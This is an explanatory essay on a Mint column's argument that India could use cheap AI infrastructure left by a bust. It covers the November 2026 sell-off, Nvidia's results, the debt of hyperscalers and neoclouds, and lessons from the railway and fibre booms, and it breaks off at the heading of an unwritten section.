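# Mint's November 2026 argument that India should plan to use cheap infrastructure left by an AI bust

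## What the column argued and what had happened in the markets

In November 2026 a column in Mint, an Indian business daily, argued that a collapse of the artificial intelligence (AI) boom could leave cheap infrastructure behind, and that India should plan to use it. The column compared the boom, which companies increasingly finance with debt, to earlier episodes of overbuilding. It also cited a 5.5% fall on November 5 in the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US share index, and 103% revenue growth at Nvidia, the American company that sells most AI chips. Nvidia published its results on November 17, so the column dates from the second half of the month.

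Similar ideas were circulating in Indian business at the time. Sunil Bharti Mittal, chairman of the telecoms group Bharti Enterprises, told the broadcaster NDTV that a cooling of American AI investment could give India room to attract more data-centre projects. EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says* (2026) reports that he too drew a comparison with the dot-com cycle, the boom in internet companies that ended in 2000. Mittal's hope depends only on American spending slowing and investors building in India instead, whereas the column's argument depends on a harsher downturn in which owners can no longer afford to keep what they have built.

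The column's conclusion depends on four conditions. Debt must push owners into selling or renting out their equipment far below cost. The equipment must stay useful long enough to be worth having, and Indian users must have access to it. India must also gain more from the cheap equipment than it loses from the bust.

### AI infrastructure and the companies that pay for it

AI infrastructure means the chips, buildings, power supply, cooling and networks that companies use to train and run AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Running the model is the computation that produces each answer to a user, and it continues for as long as people use the model. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, do most of the computation in both. Engineers first designed them to draw images on screens, but GPUs also suit the arithmetic in AI models because they perform many simple calculations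 at once.

Users can buy compute (computing capacity) as chips or rent it by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour. Cheap infrastructure could therefore reach India as second-hand machines or as lower rents on machines that stay in the United States.

The biggest buyers of this equipment are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, which use their data centres themselves and rent out computing to others. In *AI*, an opinion article in an Indian daily, Som (2026) put the planned capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% in a year. Fortune (2026) noted in June that much of this money came from the companies' own profits, which the American railway builders of the 19th century did not have to draw on. Investors long took comfort from that, but less so as borrowing has grown. By Som's account, new debt covered about 9% of hyperscalers'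 capital spending in fiscal 2024 and about 32% by mid-2026.

Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius are smaller and younger than the hyperscalers, and their main business is renting out GPUs. Without profits from a large older business to pay for the chips, they depend far more on lenders and new shareholders.

### The sell-off of November 5

On November 3 the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress. The broad market rose the next day, but shares in data-centre companies were already falling. On Thursday, November 5, nearly everything fell. The figures below for the S&P 500 and the Dow come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026), and the rest come from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

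| Index or company | What it is | Fall on November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 30 large US companies | 3.4% |
| S&P 500 | about 500 large US companies | 4.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | nearly all shares on the Nasdaq exchange | 5.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | the exchange's largest non-financial companies | 6.4% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | chip companies | 12% |
| Amazon, Alphabet | hyperscalers | 2.2% each |
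| Microsoft | hyperscaler | 3.6% |
| Nvidia | chip company | 9% |
| Advanced Micro Devices | chip company, rival to Nvidia | 17% |
| CoreWeave | neocloud | 10% |
| Nebius | neocloud | 15% |

The Nasdaq Composite had its worst day since April 2025 and closed nearly 12% below its October 6 record, more than the 10% fall that investors call a correction. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost a combined $2.5 trillion in market value. Sunny K S (2026) reported in *$2.5 Trillion Wiped Off the Nasdaq 100* that South Korea had halted trading by Friday morning.

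The decline had begun well before the vote. On October 22 the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.6%, which ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) called "the latest shudder for AI stocks". Chip shares had been falling for longer. Rastogi (2026) noted in *Dead Load* that November 5 was the semiconductor index's worst session since March 2020 and left it more than a third below its June peak.

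Most of the investors and analysts Reuters quoted attributed the sell-off to the election, which they expected to slow the building of data centres. Michael O'Rourke of the brokerage JonesTrading pointed to the governorships the Democrats had won as well as to Congress. Bruce Zaro of Granite Wealth Management expected residents to resist data centres that strain local power and water, and noted that many planned sites still lacked permits. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the data-centre capacity the US is expected to add in 2028.

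Investors also doubted that the sums going into AI would earn a return, and US interest rates had climbed in late summer, which made borrowing harder for the neoclouds. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius had each fallen by at least half since October 6. Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects by Nebius and two other data-centre companies. EconoTimes cautioned that market coverage did not establish the election as the sole cause, which seems right given that shares had been falling for a month.

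The two worries have different implications for anyone hoping to buy cheaply. If politicians and residents block new data centres, existing ones become scarcer and their owners can charge more, whereas the column's argument depends on a surplus. Delay can still ruin a particular company, because a neocloud that has borrowed to fill a data centre owes interest whether or not the building opens on time. But if compute were scarce, American buyers would probably buy the equipment of a few failed neoclouds at prices that would not be cheap for India. A general surplus requires demand for compute to fall short of what companies have built, and the political explanation for November 5 is no reason to expect that.

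### Nvidia's growth of 103%

The 103% is Nvidia's revenue growth over the same quarter a year earlier. Revenue rose from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion in the third quarter of the company's fiscal year 2027, which ended on October 25, 2026. It was up 20% from the previous quarter's $96.2 billion. Net income was $65.3 billion, roughly double the year-earlier figure.

Chips and systems for data centres brought in $107.6 billion of the total, about 93%. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's securities filing, divides that sum by type of customer. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion, and a mixed group of AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises accounted for the remaining $47.5 billion. Sales to the mixed group had grown by 195%. The growth rates imply that sales to hyperscalers rose by only about 70%, and that the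 mixed group accounted for more than half of the year's increase in data-centre revenue. Neoclouds belong to that group, and two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, were among the first customers to receive Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin. Some of Nvidia's fastest growth may therefore have come from the customers whose finances worried investors most, though the filing's categories are too broad to show how much.

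The quarter closed eleven days before the sell-off, so the 103% cannot reflect customers' response to it. Nvidia's forecast, issued on November 17, is more informative about that response. The company expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, 12% more than in the quarter just reported. But the following quarter has fourteen weeks instead of the usual thirteen, so average weekly revenue would grow by roughly 4%, a sharp slowdown from 20%. Companies often forecast cautiously, however, and Nvidia assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China. Nvidia also showed no sign of cutting its own purchasing. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer.

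### Nvidia's shares from October to late November

Nvidia's shares fell despite record results. Kaul (2026), in *Jensen Huang, the Pied Piper of AI, is back*, reported that they closed at an all-time high of $239.2 on October 6 and at $125.5 on November 20, about 47.5% lower. The fall erased close to $2.75 trillion of market value. Kaul noted that the more than 6,200 companies on India's BSE exchange were together worth about twice that.

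Doubts about AI spending explain only part of this. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, resigned in the second week of November amid reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The board reinstated him on Monday, November 23, and Nvidia's shares closed that day at $165.1, up 31.5%. They slipped to $155.40 on Tuesday, 35% below the October record. US President Donald Trump had intervened on Huang's behalf, according to Kaul, and the board acted before finishing its investigation.

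AI stocks more broadly were weak for separate reasons. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) attributed the losses on November 19, two days after Nvidia's results, to worries that the AI boom might be over. The selling had eased by November 25, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

A planner in Delhi would have learned little about the supply of cheap compute from these moves in Nvidia's share price. The shares regained almost a third of their value in one session because a man was reinstated in his job, while the number of GPUs in the world was the same as on the Friday before.

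### How far the two figures support talk of a bust

Nvidia's revenue is what its customers spend, so growth of 103% measures how much their spending rose. A cloud company pays for a GPU now and may recover the money over the following years by renting the chip out or selling services that run on it. Whether it does depends on its sales, its running costs and how long the chip stays worth using, which Nvidia's accounts don't show. An earlier Mint column, from December 2025, made this point using the example of Global Crossing, which laid undersea internet cables and went bankrupt, although the cables are still in use.

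The revenue figure counts against the claim that a bust had already begun by late October, because customers who spend $115.8 billion in a quarter can still find the money. It gives no such reassurance about later years, because equipment sales are also high during overbuilding, when companies build more capacity than customers will pay for at prices that cover its cost. Every GPU that Nvidia ships adds to the stock that owners must later keep busy, so if demand disappoints, a year of doubled sales will have made the surplus larger.

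The sell-off was a fall in share prices, whereas a bust is a collapse in funding and investment that leaves some owners unable to pay their debts. When a neocloud's shares halve, its shareholders are poorer, but the company has the same GPUs, debts and tenants as before. Its equipment comes on the market cheaply only if the company cannot pay its lenders.

Falling share prices can bring that point closer, because a company with a low share price raises less money by issuing new shares, and nervous lenders charge it more interest. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged in a securities filing quoted by Kaul that its ability to secure enough compute depends directly on raising capital on good terms.

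The price of insurance against default is a better gauge of this danger than the Nasdaq. A credit default swap pays out if a borrower fails to meet its debts. On November 5, five-year swaps on CoreWeave reached a record 1,267.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), according to The Straits Times, which means that insuring $100 of its debt cost about $12.70 a year. If creditors would recover 40% of their money after a default, as traders conventionally assume, that price corresponds to around a one-in-five chance of default each year. The true odds are probably lower, because the seller of the insurance also charges for bearing the risk. Even so, investors were treating the failure of a large neocloud as a real possibility, while the shares of Amazon and Alphabet lost 2.2%. The neoclouds look like the first sellers if there are distressed sales, in which debt forces an owner to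 sell an asset, usually for far less than it cost to build.

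## How debt can turn overbuilt infrastructure into cheap assets

An owner without debts can keep a half-empty data centre and wait for customers, but one who borrowed to build it must keep making loan payments and may have to sell if the cash runs out. The chance of cheap AI infrastructure therefore depends on how much each builder owes and how easily it can keep paying.

### What the hyperscalers owe

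The hyperscalers have borrowed the most and can best afford it. According to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026), Amazon sold bonds worth about $99 billion during 2026, Alphabet about $80 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, while Microsoft sold none.

These companies borrow because their capital spending exceeds the cash they generate. The rating agency Moody's expects Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave to spend $800 billion on capital projects in 2026. In the year to June they generated $644 billion in cash after paying dividends, according to a December 2026 report by RYT9, a Thai news site. The gap is about a fifth of the spending. Som's estimate is higher, with new debt funding 32% of hyperscalers' capital spending by mid-2026, but it covers a different period and group of companies. Moody's expects the six to spend more than $1 trillion in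 2027. In its view this will raise the risk for the banks, private credit funds and other investors who supply the money, as 界面新闻's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元* (2026) reported.

Brill manages bond portfolios at the investment firm Invesco, which may hold these companies' debt, and he is fairly calm about their borrowing. Hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their yearly EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) has grown by $323 billion. That ratio would be comfortable for most businesses. But EBITDA makes AI companies look somewhat stronger than they are, because it leaves out depreciation, the loss in equipment's value over time, and chips lose value quickly. Brill expects the group's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. He also cites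 a projection that EBITDA will grow 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which would more than double it, but much of that growth would not happen in a bust.

Bonds are only a small part of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have promised to pay. Rastogi added up their long-term debt, purchase commitments and leases that have not yet started, and got about $3.1 trillion, up from $400 billion in 2023. Their operating cash flow did not quite double over the same period, reaching $677 billion a year. In the September quarter, Amazon generated $42 billion in operating cash and spent $77 billion on capital projects. Only Microsoft still paid for all its building out of operating cash. Even so, Rastogi judged that none of the four was close to default, because the payments are spread over many years.

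Some obligations stay off the companies' balance sheets. Meta moved Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana, into a joint venture in which funds of the investment firm Blue Owl own 80%. The venture sold $27 billion of bonds to build the campus. Meta will rent it for an initial four years and guarantees the venture's value for the first 16 years, so Meta bears much of the risk that the site will lose value without recording the bonds as its own debt.

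Rating agencies cannot see all such arrangements. Mark Habib of S&P Global told reporters in October that "it is safe to assume that there is more (debt) out there" (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*). S&P had cut Oracle's rating in July to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, but Habib saw no need for further changes at that point.

### Neoclouds and private credit

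Neoclouds owe far less in total, but on much worse terms. CoreWeave had debts of $35.6 billion on June 30. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) reports that bonds it issued in June at a yield of 9.675% were yielding about 15% by mid-October, which means their price had fallen. CoreWeave keeps paying the old rate on its existing bonds, but at the new yield, every extra $1 billion it borrowed would cost about $150 million a year in interest, up from $97 million in June.

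Much of the lending to data centres comes from private credit, in which investment funds and insurers lend directly to companies instead of buying publicly traded bonds. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), called the fall in CoreWeave's bonds one of the clearest market tests yet of this lending. Banks are also exposed because they lend to the funds. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026), a blog post based largely on filings and official data, cites a US government estimate that banks had committed about $445 billion to private credit funds by mid-2025. Those funds lend to all kinds of business, so AI accounts for only part of that figure.

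Insurance rules make it hard for a weak borrower to switch lenders. According to Feeley, a US life insurer must set aside about $1 of its own capital for every $100 it lends to a company rated A-, and about $9.50 if the rating is B. A low-rated neocloud therefore has little access to the lenders best able to wait decades for repayment. Such borrowers have nonetheless become more common. High-yield bonds, which are rated below investment grade, made up about 46% of the roughly $80 billion of data-centre bonds issued by late October 2026, up from 24% in 2025.

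The tenants' finances matter as much as the neocloud's own. In March CoreWeave took a loan with an investment-grade rating at 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark US overnight rate. In August it paid 5.5 points above the benchmark for a loan that relied on customers with low credit ratings or none.

### Nvidia's guarantees

Nvidia has guaranteed some of these borrowers' obligations. By October 25 its guarantees for partners totaled up to $118 billion, $9.5 billion more than a quarter earlier, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Up to $105 billion of this supports leases on a campus in Ohio, where the developer SB Energy will house Nvidia equipment for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. That leaves about $13 billion for other partners, up from $3.5 billion the quarter before.

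The $118 billion is a ceiling on Nvidia's future payments, because it pays only if a partner defaults. Nvidia had paid nothing by October 25, and its support takes effect gradually as builders complete the sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

*Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports a different kind of help for neoclouds, which Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, described to investors in August. Nvidia promises to pay for a minimum share of a data centre's capacity. This satisfies the banks because the site will have some income even if other tenants stay away. In return, Nvidia takes a cut of the rent above that minimum. Critics call this circular financing because Nvidia supports companies that spend the money they raise on its chips. Kress answered that independent lenders still judge every deal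 on its merits and that other customers can use the equipment if a partner's plans change.

Nvidia has also announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure over time, although the parties had not yet signed final agreements.

During the telecoms boom, the telephone equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent customers money to buy their products, and the losses badly damaged Lucent when those customers failed. Sridharan and Raghavendra (2026), in *The Guarantor of Last Resort*, argue that Nvidia is much stronger. It held $57 billion in cash and securities and was generating more than $20 billion of free cash flow a quarter. They worry instead that Nvidia might stop issuing new guarantees, which would leave neoclouds unable to refinance. When they wrote in mid-November, the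 interim chief executive was Kress, who had reportedly resisted a proposed $250 billion guarantee for Ohio. Huang returned a week later, which makes an abrupt halt less likely.

### From a shortfall to a resale

An invented example shows how a data centre can end in a distressed sale without ever standing idle. Suppose a site, including its chips, costs 100 to build and 10 a year to run. The owner wants to earn the 100 back over five years with a 9% annual return. The yearly payment that achieves this is

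100 × 0.09 / (1 − 1.09⁻⁵) ≈ 25.7

With running costs added, the site needs revenue of 35.7 a year. Suppose a lender put up 70 of the 100 on the same terms. The lender should then receive 18 a year, so the owner can pay all the bills as long as revenue stays above 28.

Revenue can fall short because rival owners with spare capacity cut their prices, or because the site opens late. On November 5, the rating agency Fitch warned of delays to US data center projects, saying that regulation and slow power connections were making them harder to complete, as reported in Haberler's *Fitch, ABD'de yapay zeka veri merkezlerinde düzenleme riskinin arttığını bildirdi* (2026). Fitch was commenting on construction, not the builders' debt, but interest still falls due during a delay.

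If the example site's revenue drops to 30, shareholders earn less than they hoped, but the lender is still paid. If revenue drops to 17.7, the site still earns 7.7 more than it costs to run, so it is worth keeping open, but the owner cannot pay the lender the 18 it is owed.

The owner can survive for a while by borrowing again. Some neoclouds depend on new loans even when business is good, because their old ones fall due before the equipment has paid for itself. In October Nebius took a 364-day bridge loan from Citi while high-yield bond investors were waiting for the US elections to pass, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). Companies normally plan to repay such loans with longer-term borrowing, and may be unable to repay them if nobody will lend when the year is up.

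New lenders will look at what the equipment is worth. Feeley imagines GPUs that cost $1 billion and secure a $700 million loan. Short-term rents for Nvidia's H100 fell by about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. If resale values fell as far, the GPUs would be worth $430 million after two years, much less than the original loan. Feeley concludes that neoclouds will fail on the day they must refinance, even if customers still want their services.

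But his calculation leaves out repayments. A borrower repaying in equal instalments over five years at 9% would owe about $456 million after two years, close to what the GPUs would fetch. The danger is greatest when a borrower leaves most of the repayment until the end. Brill reports that credit investors now prefer faster repayment, completed buildings and stronger leases, so newer loans may be safer than older ones.

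If refinancing fails, the lenders can cancel debt in exchange for ownership or sell the assets. The machines usually keep running. A specialist quoted in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expected a failed company's assets to change hands and "probably be repriced".

In the example, a buyer who expects revenue of 17.7 a year and wants the same 9% return over five years will pay 30 for the site. The lender recovers 30 of its 70, and the shareholders lose their entire investment.

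| Needed each year | Built for 100 | Bought for 30 |
|---|---|---|
| To recover the price over five years at 9% | 25.7 | 7.7 |
| Running costs | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Break-even revenue | 35.7 | 17.7 |

A 70% discount on the site halves the break-even price of its computing. The saving is smaller than the discount because the new owner pays as much as the old one for electricity, staff and repairs. Even a free site would need revenue of 10 a year to cover those costs. The saving also shrinks if the chips have only three useful years left instead of five. The buyer who paid 30 would then need revenue of 21.9 a year, about 39% less than the original owner.

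Real discounts can be steeper. Feeley recalls that Global Crossing put the cost of its network at more than $15 billion. Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for a 61.5% stake when the company emerged from bankruptcy in December 2003. By then, the claims of creditors and preferred shareholders had been cut from about $11 billion to $200 million. On those terms, the whole business, including its remaining debt, was worth roughly $600 million, or 4% of what the network had cost.

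Users may pay less before any sale. In the example, rents had already fallen to 17.7 when the owner defaulted, and the buyer paid only 30 because of that fall. After the resale, the new owner can stay in business at the lower rent and has a reason to maintain the site. Indian companies that rent GPUs by the hour could therefore benefit from a surplus even if no Indian buyer acquired a data centre.

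### What can stop the chain

Hyperscalers could keep their surplus. A company such as Alphabet can run its own services on spare GPUs, order fewer new ones and wait for demand to catch up. It may still cut rental prices to fill idle machines, but it has little reason to sell them for a third of what they cost. Since hyperscalers own so much of the equipment, a bust that ruined only neoclouds would put little of it up for sale.

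A guarantee can also prevent a sale, because the lender gets paid even if the borrower fails. Nvidia might then have to pay for unwanted capacity, and it would have good reason not to rent that capacity out so cheaply that customers stopped buying new chips. But its guarantees offer the least protection in a general bust, when partners would call on them just as Nvidia's sales were falling. Investors have noticed the risk. When reports emerged in July that Nvidia might guarantee up to $250 billion in Ohio, the yearly cost of insuring $100 of its debt against default rose from 40 cents to 82 cents, according to a fund manager quoted by Gerut. That was still a small fraction of the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt in November.

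Long leases delay the effect of falling rents. OpenAI's leases in Ohio run for 20 years, and if they fix the rent, a drop in the market price of computing will not reduce the landlord's income as long as OpenAI can pay. Rastogi says OpenAI earns about $50 billion a year. Nvidia's guarantee suggests that lenders were unwilling to rely on OpenAI's promise alone.

Lenders often have good reason to wait. In the example, the lender could sell the site for 30 today or collect the 7.7 a year that the site earns after running costs. Discounted at 9%, five years of that income is worth the same as the sale. Waiting also lets the lender gain if rents recover and put off admitting a loss of 40. When CoreWeave's bonds fell again on October 22, analysts said the company had other ways to raise money (Burns, 2026, *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*). If lenders wait, weak companies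 could keep going for years, and sales could be so spread out that prices never collapse.

A buyer in a distressed sale may keep the saving rather than pass it on to users. The break-even figure of 17.7 is the least the new owner can charge and still earn its return, but if other data centres are charging 25, it can charge 25 too. Users benefit only while owners are competing to fill empty machines.

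That competition may not last. Feeley expects the buyers to be hyperscalers, other companies with strong credit ratings, and state-backed investors. If a few of them end up with most of the capacity, it will be easier for them to keep prices high. Sridharan and Raghavendra expect a glut to make AI services cheap at first, but they also think mergers and higher computing prices may follow. India might then have only a few years to use the cheap capacity.

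### Defaults and distressed sales by December 2026

By early December 2026, no large owner of AI infrastructure appears to have defaulted or sold equipment under pressure from its lenders, although small private sales could easily have gone unnoticed. Reuters described CoreWeave's bonds as trading at distressed levels, meaning investors were selling them to one another cheaply, but CoreWeave still had its data centres. On November 23, Kulp still described a neocloud's failure as a possibility that customers should plan for.

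Refinancing had become difficult, but accounts differ on how difficult. Elon Musk wrote on October 25 that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres. His company SpaceX, which has such income, had just borrowed $40 billion for GPUs and competes for the same chips. In early December, S&P thought credit was unlikely to shut off entirely in 2027, but expected weaker borrowers to pay more and lose access to the market sooner, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026).

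## What railways and fibre networks left behind

There are no distressed sales of AI infrastructure to study yet, so the evidence on what a bust leaves behind has to come from earlier booms. Commentators most often cite Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, the American railroad boom that ended in the crash of 1873, and the rush to lay fibre-optic cable that ended in 2001. In each case many investors lost heavily, and the public went on using the network for decades.

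The railway and fibre booms are famous partly because their networks survived, so they are an unusually favourable sample of what busts leave behind. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) draws on Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies, about 200 of which had booms that required physical construction. Three in four of those booms ended in a bust, and share prices in the busts fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. The busts include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s, which seldom appear in arguments about useful leftovers.

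The table below compares the three better-known cases. The British figures come from Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), and most of the American railroad figures come from Ahamed's *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026). The fibre spending figure comes from IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), and the other fibre figures come from *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026), a paper by a Bengaluru policy institute.

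| | British railways, 1844–1850 | American railroads, 1865–1873 | US fibre networks, 1998–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 7.3% of GDP in the peak year, 1847 | nearly 5% of GDP at the peak | over $100 billion in three years, or roughly 0.35% of GDP a year |
| Main source of money | individuals buying shares | bonds | borrowing by telecoms companies |
| What companies built | about 4,500 miles of line, tripling the network | about 35,000 miles of line, doubling the network | about 80 million miles of fibre |
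| Investors' losses | share prices fell 64% | a third of bonds stopped paying interest | most of the builders went bankrupt |
| Recovery | 11 years until revenue per mile regained its 1845 level | about 5 years' delay to the network's growth | about 10 years to absorb the spare capacity |

Ahamed puts spending on AI infrastructure at 2–3% of American GDP a year. That is several times the size of the fibre boom but below the peak of either railway boom.

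### Britain's railway mania

British railway companies needed Parliament's approval before they could force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 805 miles of new line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, when the country had 2,000 to 3,000 miles in service. By the early 1850s companies had built about half of the approved miles.

Almost all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. The buyer of a £20 share might pay £1 up front and owe the rest whenever the company called for it. Partly for this reason, the surplus of track kept growing for years after investors had soured on railways. Share prices peaked in July 1845, but spending peaked two years later, and in 1850 it was still as high as in 1845. Shareholders would also rather finish a line and earn a little from it than abandon it and earn nothing.

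Odlyzko traces the losses to several errors in the forecasts. Companies had officially projected profits of about 7% of capital, although investors hoped for 10%. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, running costs were half of revenue instead of 40%, and revenue was 30–40% below the projections.

A railway line that its promoters expected to build for £100 would need revenue of about £11.70 a year to make £7 after spending 40% of that revenue on running costs. If the line cost £150 and took in 35% less than planned, its revenue would be £7.60. If running costs then took half of that, it would make £3.80 a year, a return of 2.5%, when government bonds paid about 3%. That is close to the average dividend of around 2% that Goswami reports.

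This disappointing line still earned twice what it cost to run, so there was no reason to close it. A buyer who wanted a 5% return, which was normal for company shares at the time, could have paid £76 for it, about half what it cost to build.

Ordinary shareholders bore most of the loss. Charlotte Brontë's shares, originally priced at £50, rose to £120 and had fallen to £20 by late 1849. Bondholders and owners of preference shares, which pay their dividends first, almost always did well. So did people who had sold or leased small lines to bigger companies during the boom.

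Total railway revenue rose every year from 1843 to 1857, but at first the network grew faster than revenue did. Revenue per mile fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848 and did not regain its 1845 level until 1856. Revenue per mile is only a rough measure of how full the lines were, because a busy line with low fares also earns little per mile. Freight did much to fill the added track. Between 1845 and 1856, revenue from goods grew fivefold, while revenue from passengers less than tripled.

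By then Britain needed more railways. The network grew from 10,433 miles in 1860 to 15,537 in 1870, according to *The Railway Mania of the 1860s*, a history of the next boom. It peaked at about 20,000 miles around the First World War.

Some of that track duplicated other lines. Mark Casson estimates that a better design could have replaced the network of 1914 with 25–35% less track, at a similar saving in cost. On 20,000 miles, that would be 5,000 to 7,000 miles of unnecessary line. Odlyzko (2016) examines this estimate in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*. He attributes much of the waste to the 1830s and 1840s, but doubts that central planning would have avoided it, because very few people at the time understood how demand would grow.

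An earlier British railway boom ended differently. According to Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, companies invested about £70 million in railways from the mid-1830s. Share prices soon collapsed, but the lines opened, traffic arrived, and by 1843–44 the original investors were earning more than government bonds paid. Anyone who had waited for those railways to become cheap would have been disappointed. Investors also learned to hold their shares when prices fell, and lost money by doing so later in the 1840s.

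### The American railroads and the crash of 1873

American railroad companies raised more than three-quarters of their money by selling bonds. This makes them a closer match for today's neoclouds than the British companies, which could cut their dividends in a bad year.

The railroad companies' finances were weak before the crash. Companies had built duplicate lines and expanded into thinly populated states such as Michigan and Wisconsin, where there was little traffic. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 companies were paying dividends. European funding was also shrinking after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. The Rothschilds, who ran the world's largest bank, would underwrite American railroad bonds only with a US government guarantee, which Congress would not have given.

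Jay Cooke, the most prominent banker in the United States, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. By the start of 1873 he had raised $14 million. Ahamed writes that Cooke then lent the railway money from his own bank, although its depositors could withdraw at any time. On September 18 the big New York banks refused to lend him any more, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years a third of the country's railroad bonds were no longer paying interest, and construction of new lines had almost stopped.

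The Northern Pacific had laid less than a third of its planned track when the money ran out, and it did not reach the Pacific coast until 1883. Until then, it was of little use to anyone who wanted to cross the continent. An unfinished asset may be very cheap, but only a buyer who can afford to complete it can benefit.

More booms and failures followed. By 1897, according to Goswami, companies controlling about a third of the country's track had gone through bankruptcy. The banker J. P. Morgan reorganised many of them, and the network carried American freight and passengers for another half-century.

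The economy suffered badly in the meantime. The contraction that began in 1873 lasted more than five years. In Britain, railway spending and failed harvests had contributed to a financial panic in 1847, but the government ended it by telling the Bank of England to disregard the law and lend freely, and railway building continued. At the height of the British boom, railway construction employed about twice as many men as the army, and some historians think those jobs helped the country avoid a revolution in 1848. American builders depended on selling new bonds, so their workers had no such protection when investors stopped buying.

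### Dark fibre and cheap bandwidth

A fibre-optic cable carries data as pulses of light through strands of glass. Much of the cost of a land route comes from getting permission to dig a trench and then digging it, so companies bury many more strands than they need at first. Spare strands that are not connected to equipment for sending and receiving light are called dark fibre, and having some is a sensible precaution.

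American telecoms companies went far beyond that. Goswami estimates that 85–95% of their fibre was unused at the peak of the boom. His total of 80 million miles must count each strand separately, since one cable can hold hundreds of strands. His figures are second-hand and probably reliable only to an order of magnitude. For instance, he puts the cost at hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-distance networks at around $100 billion, in line with IEEE ComSoc's figure.

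Extravagant forecasts helped justify building the fibre networks. Executives at the telecoms company WorldCom told audiences that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a rate that would multiply it by almost 2,000 in three years. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year, which would multiply it by eight in the same period.

If a tenth of the strands were in use, even traffic that doubled every year should have filled the rest in a little over three years. But the surplus lasted about a decade, which implies that the number of strands in use grew by only about 26% a year. Better equipment explains much of the difference. It could send more colours of light, each with its own stream of data, through a single strand, so owners could carry the extra traffic without lighting many new strands. This also kept old cable useful, because owners could upgrade the equipment at each end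 without replacing the cable.

WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, and the new owners of such networks could afford to charge much less. According to Goswami, bandwidth had become cheap enough by 2003 for companies to build data-heavy businesses that would previously have been uneconomic. Consumer internet services, online shopping and cloud computing grew by using this cheap capacity.

Much of the money spent on telecoms in those years left users no cheap infrastructure. Odlyzko counts Europe's 3G mobile licence auctions, which cost operators about €100 billion, as a disaster on the same scale as American long-distance fibre. The money went to governments for permission to use radio frequencies, and the operators still had to build the networks. The industry also pursued an "all-optical network", which would have switched data as light without converting it to electrical signals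 along the way, but IEEE ComSoc noted in 2025 that nobody had yet built one.

The telecoms bust did less damage to the wider economy than the railroad bust of 1873. The Nasdaq lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, erasing about $5 trillion, but the American recession of 2001 lasted only eight months. One likely reason is that fibre had accounted for a far smaller share of the economy than the railroads had. Judged by share of the economy, a halt to AI construction could do more damage than the telecoms bust did.

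AI has no equivalent of that dark fibre yet. In Northern Virginia, the largest American data-centre market, less than 1% of rentable space was vacant in 2024, although companies that buy their own GPUs often leave them idle more than half the time. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. To also cover the data centres due over the next two years, revenue would have to grow 64% a year, or about 2.7-fold in total. By the time their boom ended, the telecoms companies had built far more capacity than customers were paying for. AI companies would reach a similar position only if revenue fell well short of that growth while construction went ahead.

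### Who gained

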